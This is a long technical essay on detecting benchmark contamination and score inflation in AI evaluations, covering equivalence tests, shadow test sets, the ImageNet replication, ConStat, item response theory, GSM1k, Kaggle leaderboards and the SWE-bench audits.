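FrontierMath's easier tiers contain 290 problems. OpenAI has all of them, but Epoch AI withholds the solutions to 53. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the other 53. Epoch AI correctly reports that the difference is not significant. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 25 points, and with so few withheld solutions, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more. The results are therefore consistent both with no inflation and with a score inflated by 15 points.

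An equivalence test, which evaluators can use to check how well two tracks match, also works for a single system's gap. The null hypothesis is now that the true gap is at least as large as the tolerated margin, and the data have to reject it. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval and declares the tracks equivalent for that system if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end.)

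Suppose another model scores 84% on the 1,000 public items and 82% on the 300 shadow items. The ordinary test gives z = 0.8, which is far from significant. The 90% interval runs from about −2 to 6 points, so the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points fails too, and the data are inconclusive. If the same two scores came from 3,000 items on each track, the 90% interval would shrink to between 0.4 and 3.6 points. The gap would be statistically significant but smaller than the margin, so it would probably be real, though too small to matter by the evaluator's own standard.

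Showing that two tracks are equivalent takes slightly more items than detecting a gap between them. Each track needs about 1,100 items for a 5-point margin, or about 3,050 for a 3-point margin, to give a clean system with 80% accuracy an 80% chance of passing. Evaluators who cannot use that many items can at least follow Kaplan, who reports how large a change the test could have missed whenever it finds none.

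### Deciding before scoring

An evaluator who has already seen the scores can nearly always find a reasonable-looking analysis choice that changes the verdict. The choice between Fisher's test and the simple formula changed it for FrontierMath's hardest tier, and grouping by repository changed it in the example above. Evaluators should therefore write down the margin, the test and the significance threshold before scoring anything. They should also specify in advance which version of each system counts, how many times they will run each item, which items they will treat as a group, and which systems share a correction for multiple testing.

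The margin should depend on what people use the score for. If buyers choose between systems that are 3 points apart on a leaderboard, a 5-point margin is too generous. The evaluator should then check whether the shadow set is large enough for the chosen margin, while there is still time to write more items and before a developer asks to be cleared. With 1,000 public and 300 shadow items, a completely clean system that scores 84% would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin only about a third of the time. With an 8-point margin, it would pass about 90% of the time.

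An evaluator who has to change the analysis plan should publish the results under both versions. *AgentFairBench* does this for its tests of discrimination. Its original plan applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to every tested combination of model, domain and prompt, but the team changed the rule after noticing that some of these combinations counted overlapping data twice. Four results remained significant under the revised rule. Six would have done so under the original rule, and three under a stricter correction.

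## Separating exposure from a harder shadow set

The model that scored 84% on 1,000 public items and 78% on 300 shadow items may have a gap because of exposure and tuning, or the shadow items may be harder. Testing it on more items, even 100,000 on each track, would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't identify its cause.

### Three parts of a gap

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a gap into three parts. Written with scores instead of error rates, their formula is

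> public score − shadow score = (public score − P) + (P − S) + (S − shadow score)

where P is the score the system would get on an endless supply of new items made like the public ones, and S is its score on an endless supply made like the shadow ones.

Suppose that P is 81% and S is 79% for the model in the example. Then 84 − 81 = 3 points of the gap come from exposure and tuning, along with any luck on the public items, 81 − 79 = 2 points come from harder shadow items, and 79 − 78 = 1 point comes from bad luck on the 300 shadow items. Recht and colleagues call these parts the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalization gap. The evaluator sees only the 84 and the 78. Those scores would be the same if P were 84% and S were 78%, but then the whole gap would come from harder shadow items.

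After a random split, P equals S, so the difficulty part of the gap disappears. Anyone who instead writes or collects the shadow items later has to estimate that part.

### The ImageNet replication

Recht and colleagues faced this problem with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that image classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade. To measure the effect on scores, the team built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period and hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. They also built a 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

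Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier fell from 83% to 72%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point either way, so chance could not explain the drop.

The results count against tuning as the cause of the drop. Later classifiers came after more rounds of tuning on the same images, so tuning should have made them lose more than earlier ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the better classifiers lost slightly less. AlexNet, an early neural network, dropped 12.5 points, while the best classifier dropped 10.7. Each additional point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 additional points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.7.

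Part of this pattern comes from counting in percentages, because the same increase in difficulty lowers a classifier near 50% by more points than one near 90%. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits better on the probit scale, which expresses each accuracy as a distance on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). In their simple model of skill and difficulty, a uniform increase in difficulty lowers every classifier by the same amount on that scale. AlexNet dropped by 0.31 and the best classifier by 0.36, so the newer one did not hold up better. Still, years of further tuning had widened the gap only slightly, if at all, so tuning is unlikely to have caused most of it.

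Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the preserved ranking is limited evidence. The ranking would also have been preserved if tuning had made every classifier lose about the same number of points.

Their better evidence for difficulty came from choosing the new images in three ways. They recorded each image's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked it as showing its category. The main test set matched the selection frequencies of the original images, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. Accuracy was only 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the most frequently picked images. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool, but the choice among them changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the accuracy range across all the later neural networks in the study.

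### Why the replacement images were harder

The new images were harder even though the team had matched selection frequencies. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself. About ten workers had judged each image, so every selection frequency was a rough estimate. The Flickr candidate pool also contained many more unclear images than ImageNet, which its creators had already filtered. A Flickr image selected by 8 of 10 workers was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same result to be a mediocre image whose selection frequency was too high by chance.

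Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, you keep about one in a thousand of them. These fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, so you can only distinguish them with new flips.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the replacements 80.7%, whereas in the first study's ratings the replacements had scored slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. They also repeated the matching on the first study's data using five workers per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy ratings were causing it.

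They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would have been on replacement images that truly matched the originals. Reweighting the images by their new ratings cut the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Fully modeling the noise that remains even with 40 ratings cut it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Selection therefore explained about 8.1 of the 11.7 points. After this correction, each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so newer classifiers no longer appeared to have an advantage.

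Nobody knows what caused the other 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the effect of tuning from that of further differences between the image sets. They suspect that part of the gap is more selection bias, because their model does not account for some workers being stricter than others.

Writers of a shadow set can make the same mistake. Suppose they want items that a certain model solves in 8 of 10 runs, to match a group of public items, but most of their candidates are harder than that. Many of the candidates that reach 8 out of 10 will be harder items that the model solved that often by luck, so the finished shadow set will be too hard even though its recorded difficulty matches. More runs reduce this error but never remove it. In an illustrative case from Engstrom and colleagues, matching on 10 ratings per image yields a set that is 71% like the target and 29% like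 the unfiltered pool. With 40 ratings, the target's share rises to 91%. Writers should therefore choose items using one set of runs, then measure the difficulty of both the public and shadow items again on fresh runs.

### Subtracting the gap of reference models

Instead of trying to make the tracks equally hard, an evaluator can measure how much harder the shadow track is by scoring other systems on both. Economists call this approach *difference-in-differences*:

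> excess = gap of the tested system − average gap of the reference models

Suppose five reference models, which the evaluator believes to be clean, took the same 1,000 public and 300 shadow items as the model that scored 84% on the public items and 78% on the shadow items.

| Reference model | Shadow score | Public score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 71% | 5 |
| B | 72% | 76% | 4 |
| C | 76% | 80% | 4 |
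| D | 80% | 84% | 4 |
| E | 86% | 89% | 3 |
| Average | 76% | 80% | 4 |

Clean systems show an average gap of 4 points on these items, so the excess is 6 − 4 = 2 points, or one third of what looked like inflation.

The error of the excess needs some care, because all six models answered the same items. If the shadow track happens to contain a few very hard questions, they lower everybody's shadow score, and most of that effect cancels in the subtraction. To take account of this, the evaluator works item by item:

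> eᵢ = (1 if the tested system solved item i, otherwise 0) − (share of reference models that solved it)
>
> excess = average eᵢ on the public track − average eᵢ on the shadow track
>
> SE(excess) = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of eᵢ on the public and shadow tracks. The average is 84 − 80 = 4 points in public and 78 − 76 = 2 on the shadow track, which again gives an excess of 2. If the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.34, the standard error is 2.2 points. An evaluator who instead calculated a separate error for each gap and combined them, as though the reference models had answered other questions, would get about 3.3 (assuming that the share of reference models solving an item has a standard deviation of 0.3).

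The 95% interval for the excess runs from about −2 to 6 points. Unlike the raw gap, the excess is not significant, so these data are not a good reason to accuse the developer.

Even a standard error of 2.2 points is too low if clean systems differ in their true gaps. One may be relatively better at topics that are common on the public track, and another at topics that are common on the shadow track. If the true gaps had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for comparing one more system with the average of five would be 3.1 points. Adding items cannot reduce the part of the error that comes from differences among systems. The evaluator needs more than five clean systems to estimate how much their gaps vary.

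Comparing a model's gap with that of a clean reference model can help separate exposure from difficulty. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng of models' answers to original benchmark items and to paraphrases of them. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals, so the raw gap would have made all of them look contaminated. Xiao and Cheng compared each deliberately trained model's gap with that of the clean base model it came from. Training on the leaked test set widened the gap by 18.7 points, while training on the benchmark's legitimate training questions narrowed it by 1.2.

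Opoku and Banahene replace the clean base model with a bank of control items that were never public. Each control item has a first version, written like a public item, and later rewrites that follow the same rules as the rewrites of public items. Any difference in the tested system's scores between first versions and rewrites of these items must come from the rewriting. The method compares a system with itself, which is useful when nobody knows which other systems are clean.

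The control items may not behave quite like the benchmark items, so Opoku and Banahene allow for a mismatch of up to ρ points. Suppose the gap on the benchmark lies between 2 and 10 points, the gap on the control items lies between −1 and 3, and ρ is 1. The effect of exposure then lies between 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 points. Since nobody knows the right ρ, they fix a range of values in advance and show the result for each.

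Plain subtraction also assumes that a harder shadow set lowers every system's score by the same number of points, and the ImageNet results show why that can fail. If the reference models had a public average of 50% and a shadow average of 46%, their gap would still be 4 points. But the same shift on the probit scale would predict a public score of about 81% for a system that scores 78% on the shadow track, so the excess would be 3 points instead of 2. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by using reference models of similar ability to the tested system. Otherwise, they need to know how the expected gap changes with the score.

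### ConStat

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) estimates that relationship from the reference models. Its four-step method predicts a system's score on a public benchmark from its score on a second set of items, and treats any excess over the prediction as inflation.

1. Score the tested system and a varied group of reference models on both sets. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from developers such as Meta, Google and Microsoft, and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.

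2. Sort the reference models' scores on each set separately and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. This is percentile matching. If a score of 76% is in the middle of the group on the shadow items and 80% is in the middle on the public items, then 76% on one corresponds to 80% on the other. Educational testers convert scores between versions of an exam in the same way, under the name *equipercentile equating*.

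3. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve gives an expected public score for every shadow score. Subtracting this expected score from the actual public score gives the excess.

4. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of both the reference models and the items. The spread of the results yields a lower bound for the excess and a p-value.

In the example with five reference models, a shadow score of 78% falls halfway between C and D, so the expected public score is 82% and the excess is 2 points. The curve gives the same result as plain subtraction because the models around 78% all have 4-point gaps. A system with a shadow score of 86% would have an expected gap of 3 points.

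In an illustrative case from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the second set, a raw gap of 12 points. But the original is much harder for the reference models, and those that score 60% on the second set typically score only 37% on the original. The excess is therefore 72 − 37 = 35 points (p = 0.01%), and the raw gap misses nearly two thirds of this inflation.

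The team tested each part of the method by simulating clean models 1,000 times under various conditions. A plain comparison of the two scores produced many false alarms when the original items were slightly easier. Adjusting for the average and spread of the reference scores failed when the relationship was curved. Pairing each reference model's own two scores, instead of pairing by rank, failed when those scores were noisy. The complete method worked in every scenario. However, the simulated model under test was always equally good at both sets, so the simulations could not show how the method treats a clean model that is better suited to one set.

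### What the choice of second set reveals

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as a score higher than the system's other scores would predict, whatever the cause. They distinguish three kinds, depending on the second set used for comparison.

| Kind | Second set | Example for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same items in new words | Rewordings by GPT-4 Turbo |
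| Sample-specific | New items of the same sort | About 1,000 new problems by GPT-4 Turbo |
| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same ability | MathQA |

A matched shadow set measures the sample-specific effect of exposure. Reworded items are quicker to make but miss much more of the effect. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on leaked arithmetic problems and compared their accuracy on those problems with their accuracy on problems that had not leaked. The leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. An evaluator who compared the two wordings would have found a gap of only 6 points.

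Comparing a system's scores on two different benchmarks is risky because even uncontaminated systems can score very differently on them. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA score predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the answer format caused the gap. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA required it to choose an option immediately, and Phi-2 was a small model whose training had focused on reasoning. The gap counts as benchmark-specific contamination by their definition, but it is not evidence that test questions leaked.

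Even a sample-specific excess can have causes other than leaked items. Three models then at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with thousands of entries, each had an excess of about 7 points on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest this could be adaptive overfitting, caused by choosing models by their benchmark scores. ConStat removes the effect of difficulty from a gap but doesn't separate exposure from adaptive overfitting.

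### A test on deliberately exposed models

To test the method, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained versions of Phi-2 and a small Llama 2 model on half of a benchmark, some on the original items and others on rewordings. They kept the other half to measure the true effect of this exposure. After discarding nine failed training runs, they had 61 models.

ConStat found sample-specific contamination in 60 of the 61 models (98.4%). The one it missed had an effect of around 5 points. It also found syntax-specific contamination in 89.1% of the 46 models that had trained on original wordings. The best of five exposure detectors detected 71% and 85%, respectively, even though the team had tuned its threshold on items known to be clean, which a real evaluator would not have.

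One of the Llama models shows again why rewordings are a poor second set. It had trained on reworded GSM8K problems, and its accuracy was 50 points higher on the half it had seen than on the other half. Its excess was 56 points when compared with new problems but −7 points when compared with another set of rewordings, so a test using those rewordings would not have flagged it.

The estimated excess followed the true effect closely across all the models (r² = 0.94), but it tended to be too high. On GSM8K, 17 of the 18 estimates were above the measured effect, and the average error was 3.6 points. One possible reason is that the models learned something from the leaked half that helped on the other half but not on GPT-4's imitations. An error of that size hardly matters for an effect of 50 points but does for one of 5, so ConStat's smaller estimates are best read as rough, particularly when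 a language model wrote the second set. Since all 61 models had trained on test items, the 98.4% figure doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model.

### The same calculation for human examinees

Educational testers have long made this kind of prediction for people. Exams such as the GRE, used for graduate admissions, reuse questions because new ones are expensive, and some examinees memorise questions and pass them on. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the GRE and memorise as many questions as they could. Xi Wang (2016), in *Detecting Candidate Preknowledge of Items Using A Predictive Checking Method*, divides an exam into secure items, which few people have seen, and exposed items, which have been in use for a while. She estimates each examinee's ability from the secure items, uses that estimate to predict their score on the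 exposed items, and flags examinees who do much better than predicted.

The prediction relies on *item response theory*, a family of models that treat each answer as the result of a person's ability and an item's properties. A common version is

> probability of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the examinee's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak examinees, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The testers estimate a, b and c from many examinees' answers, so these values do the work of ConStat's difficulty curve.

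Suppose an examinee's secure items give an ability estimate of θ = 0, with a standard error of 0.4. The exposed part has 20 items with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so the expected score is 10. If θ were exactly 0, the score would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and a score of 17 would be 3.1 standard deviations above the expected score. But the examinee's true ability may be 0.4, which would give an expected score of 12. Accounting for the uncertainty in θ raises the standard deviation to about 3, so a score of 17 is only 2.3 standard deviations above the prediction. Wang's method accounts for this uncertainty by drawing many plausible abilities and simulating a score for each. In her simulations, the false alarm rate stayed close to or below the intended rate, and the method worked well when a moderate or large share of the exposed items had leaked.

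*Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Likelihood Ratio Test and Score Test* (Sinharay, 2017) offers two quicker statistics. The likelihood ratio test checks whether two abilities, one for the secure items and one for the exposed items, explain a person's answers much better than a single ability does. For honest examinees, both statistics approximately follow a standard normal distribution, so finding the threshold requires no simulation.

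Most such methods require a list of the leaked items, and Cao (2025) warns in *Advancing test security* that they perform much worse when the list is wrong or incomplete. Public benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Developers can access the whole public track, but a system may have seen only some of it. If a leak raises accuracy by 20 points on 100 of 1,000 items, the public score rises by 2 points, and few shadow sets are large enough to detect a change that small.

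A flag is also weaker evidence when few people cheat. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* estimates that between 1.2% and 3.7% of students in six anatomy exams at the University of Porto knew items in advance. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a method for adaptive tests that catches 80% of such examinees and wrongly flags 3% of the others when 15 of 28 items have leaked. If 30 of 1,000 examinees had prior knowledge, the method would correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag 29.

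Researchers have begun to fit item response models to AI systems. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) does so with 192 language models and 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, and lists detecting cheating as a possible use. With that many systems, an evaluator could in principle estimate every item's difficulty and predict a public score from any set of shadow items.

### When the reference models are exposed too

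All these methods assume that the reference models were not exposed to the public items. This is doubtful for popular benchmarks because most models train on text from the same web. If exposure accounts for 3 points of the five reference models' 4-point gap, the shadow items are only 1 point harder, and the tested model's true excess is 5 points, not 2. If every model gained equally from leaks, all of them would have a measured excess of zero.

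Dekoninck and colleagues point out that exposed reference models make their test more conservative, because they raise the expected score and so make it harder to flag a clean model. This protects developers from false accusations, but the test can miss real inflation. A clean system compared with an exposed group would also score lower than expected on the public items, and a two-sided test might then show a significant difference in the opposite direction from inflation.

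Educational testers face the same problem. When many examinees know the leaked items, the items look easier than they are, and cheating becomes harder to detect. Wang describes a simulation by Shu in which the share of cheaters ranged from 5% to 70%, and the detection method caught a smaller proportion of them as that share grew. In another simulation she reviews, distorted item difficulties also sharply increased false alarms.

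One partial remedy is to test each reference model against the others. When Dekoninck and colleagues did this, they found five cases of sample-specific contamination among their 20 models, with estimated effects of 3 to 8 points. They removed Mistral 7B, which had two of the five, and kept Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B, which had the other three, to avoid false alarms elsewhere. This check can detect models that are more exposed than the rest of the group, but not exposure that all the models share.

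They also argue that relative results are enough for choosing between models. This is fair when leaks raise both scores equally, say by 5 points, because the ranking doesn't change. But a buyer who wants to know whether a system solves 84% of such problems needs the absolute figure.

Models from before the benchmark's release have not been exposed to its items, but they are usually too weak to be good references, as with the TruthfulQA twin. The best baseline comes from scoring strong models before any items are public, as Patel and colleagues did for *GIM*. As models improve, though, they will score above every model in the baseline, and the evaluator will have to extrapolate the fitted curve beyond its data.

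Most existing benchmarks have no such baseline, so an evaluator can only guess how much of the reference models' gap comes from exposure. Publishing a range, as Opoku and Banahene do for their control items, is then better than publishing a single figure. If the reference gap is 4 points and 0 to 3 of those might come from leaks, the model that scored 84% on the public set and 78% on the shadow set has an estimated excess of 2 to 5 points, before allowing for sampling error.

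## What measured gaps have shown

The best-known public-versus-shadow comparison for language models is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It tested a wide range of models on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark that OpenAI published in 2021, and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to match it. Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no gap.

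### GSM1k

For each new problem, an annotator looked at three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote another of about the same length. The team used no language models. Other annotators then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded those where the two answers differed. This cut 2,108 drafts to 1,419, and a quality audit left 1,375. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, and larger numbers can cause models to make mistakes, so the team removed another 170 problems to make the two distributions of answers more similar.

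The team compared GSM1k with GSM8K in three ways. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. The new problems may therefore be slightly easier, though with so few people the difference could be chance. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets. This is weak evidence that the sets are equally hard, because models that old solve very few problems in either one.

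Fifty published GSM1k problems also failed the embedding check that Haimes and colleagues used for their shadow version of TruthfulQA. This is a reason for caution, but the check compares what the texts mean, and problems can differ in meaning without being harder. Zhang and colleagues describe GSM1k and GSM8k as highly similar but not identically distributed.

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so for a model that gets about 80% right, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points. Chance cannot explain a gap of 8 points but could explain one of 3. The pattern across related models is more convincing than any single gap. Nearly every release of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, regardless of model size, scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Claude models tended to score slightly higher on GSM1k.

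A model with an inflated score could still solve problems it had not seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k but solved more than half of its problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

To find out whether leaked problems caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned it higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.6 (Spearman r² = 0.36), so text probability accounted for about a third of the variation in gap rank. This fits partial memorisation, but a model may also assign the text high probability because it trained on many similar problems. Adaptive overfitting and noise could explain much of the remaining variation.

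### Why the strongest models had little or no gap

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gaps among frontier models. These models may have been trained on GSM8K problems and still be able to solve new ones just as well, or their developers may have been more careful to keep test items out of the training data. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company would have protected only its largest model.

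High baseline scores could also explain the small frontier gaps, without assuming better reasoning or more care. By June 2024, top models were scoring over 95% on GSM8K. A model that could reach 95% without a leak has at most 5 points to gain from one, and if GSM1k is a little easier than GSM8K, the measured gap would understate that gain. The small gaps are therefore good evidence that those models could do school arithmetic, but we can infer little from them about whether the models had seen the test.

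Evaluators can't simply repeat the study on today's models. Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so the training data of models trained since then may include it.

### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

Test writers can never be certain that a shadow set written to match a public one is equally difficult. Kaggle contests mostly avoid this problem because their organisers usually split one test set at random into public and private parts. Roelofs and colleagues analysed 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little adaptive overfitting.

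The most detailed analysis covered the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps. One of them had a non-random split, one used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three each had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 items.

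In the four contests with the most submissions, the top tenth showed no visible gap between public and private scores in two contests and a gap of about one point in the other two. Scores were higher on the public items in one of those and on the private items in the other. Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, who have the most to gain from chasing the public score.

A finer test did find some signs of overfitting. In most of the four contests, small p-values were more common than chance would produce. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as would be expected if teams were gradually adapting to the public items. Roelofs and colleagues note that similar submissions produce similar p-values, and conclude that some overfitting may have happened but was too small to matter.

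Kaggle's reassuring results are partly due to the size of its test sets, so they may not extend to smaller AI benchmarks. The contest with the most submissions had 35,247, scored on 249,344 public items. Even if all of those submissions had been equally good and had varied independently, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.4 percentage points above its true accuracy. On a 1,000-item benchmark with a true accuracy of 84%, the luckiest of the same number of submissions would score almost 5 points too high. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, but many language model benchmarks have a few hundred.

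Kaggle's rules also help limit gaming. Entrants receive the test items without the answers, so they cannot train on the answers directly. Only the private score decides who wins, so entrants have reason to distrust their own public scores. A company announcing a new model usually has the opposite incentive, because the public score is what readers see.

Memorisation can raise public and hidden scores equally, leaving no gap between them. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* describes a 2026 competition with 4,355 teams in which the same programs generated the public and hidden puzzles. The paper reports that the winner scored 0.92 on the private leaderboard by having the model memorise a catalogue of 4,205 entries for one type of puzzle and then check the candidates. Such a catalogue helps as much on hidden puzzles as on public ones.

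### The CODS 2025 challenge

A much smaller competition for AI agents produced a more alarming result. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which agents carried out industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in chillers. All teams used the language model Llama 3 70B. In one track they improved the instructions for producing a plan, and in the other the code that carried it out. Teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios during development. The organisers then ran each team's highest-scoring entry on 11 hidden scenarios.

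| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Average change | −11.30 | −1.40 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The execution track had almost no average gap, but the public scores did not predict the hidden ones. One team that led on the public score fell from 72.73 to 45.45 on the hidden score, and two others rose from 45.45 to 63.64. An average gap near zero can therefore hide large changes for individual systems.

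Patel, Shyalika and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance is too strong for a sample of 13 teams. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. The scores are also coarse. Each scenario is worth 9.09 points, so the leader fell from 8 scenarios to 5, and the other two teams rose from 5 to 7.

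The 11.3-point drop in planning amounts to about one and a quarter scenarios per team. Averaging over 20 teams makes the drop look more reliable than it is, because all the teams faced the same 22 scenarios. If the share of teams that solve a scenario has a standard deviation of 30 points across scenarios, the standard error of the average drop is about 13 points. The hidden scenarios also involved kinds of equipment that the teams had not seen, so they may have been harder. Since the organisers chose each team's entry by its public score, some of the chosen entries had probably scored well on the public scenarios partly by luck.

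The rules encouraged teams to optimize for the public score, which counted for 60% of each track's result, while the hidden score counted for 30%. The drop may well include some adaptive overfitting, but 11 scenarios in each set are too few to measure how much.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The most consequential evidence in coding over the past year came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with no shadow set. It has 500 software repairs from 12 public Python projects, and developers commonly reported their scores on it when they released a new model. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had assembled the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and asked others to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and exposure as the reasons.

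The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% of them were faulty. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one specific solution. In one task, for instance, a repair passes only if the new code contains a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

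These faults give a larger advantage to models that have seen the official repairs. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass, while a skilled programmer who has never seen the repair is unlikely to guess it. A system that failed all 82 of the faulty tasks could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little to gain except on tasks where memory helps.

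OpenAI first noticed exposure in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning recalled that Django, a web framework, had introduced it around version 4.1. (A programmer who followed Django closely might have remembered that too.)

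To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about every task for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 produced the official repair for one task after receiving a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code that another repair had changed. Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of a task's description and repair, including exact line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 could see the official solutions while asking questions, a second model checked that it had not revealed too much.

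This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how many each had seen or how much the exposure raised their scores. OpenAI states that scores increasingly reflect exposure. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with matched unseen tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it had questioned models about that benchmark, it had found fewer and milder cases of exposure, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix. SWE-bench Pro also has the 858 held-out problems that mirror its 731 public ones, and the 276 from startup companies' code.

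OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Coding models did improve greatly over that time, but we can't tell from the public scores alone whether all 57 points reflect that improvement. Comparing them with scores on the 858 held-out tasks could help. At 80% accuracy, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the comparison would reliably detect a gap of about 6 points. Both figures are somewhat larger in practice because tasks from the same project are related.

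OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro in the same way as its predecessor. AI agents, with a final human check, classed 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and software engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

Some of the broken tasks make the benchmark too easy because their tests accept incomplete repairs. Excluding those, about 23% to 25% of the tasks have requirements that a correct solution could miss, and a system that failed all of these tasks would score at most 75% to 77%. The best model reached 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them. It may have guessed well, followed the project's usual conventions, or remembered the official repairs, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done on SWE-bench Verified. A shadow score would help here too, since only exposure to the public tasks should raise the public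 score above the shadow score.

Another comparison from late 2026 uses altered tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE consists of 113 coding tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit exposure. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two current models scored lower on the altered versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets this as a sign of overfitting to familiar tasks.

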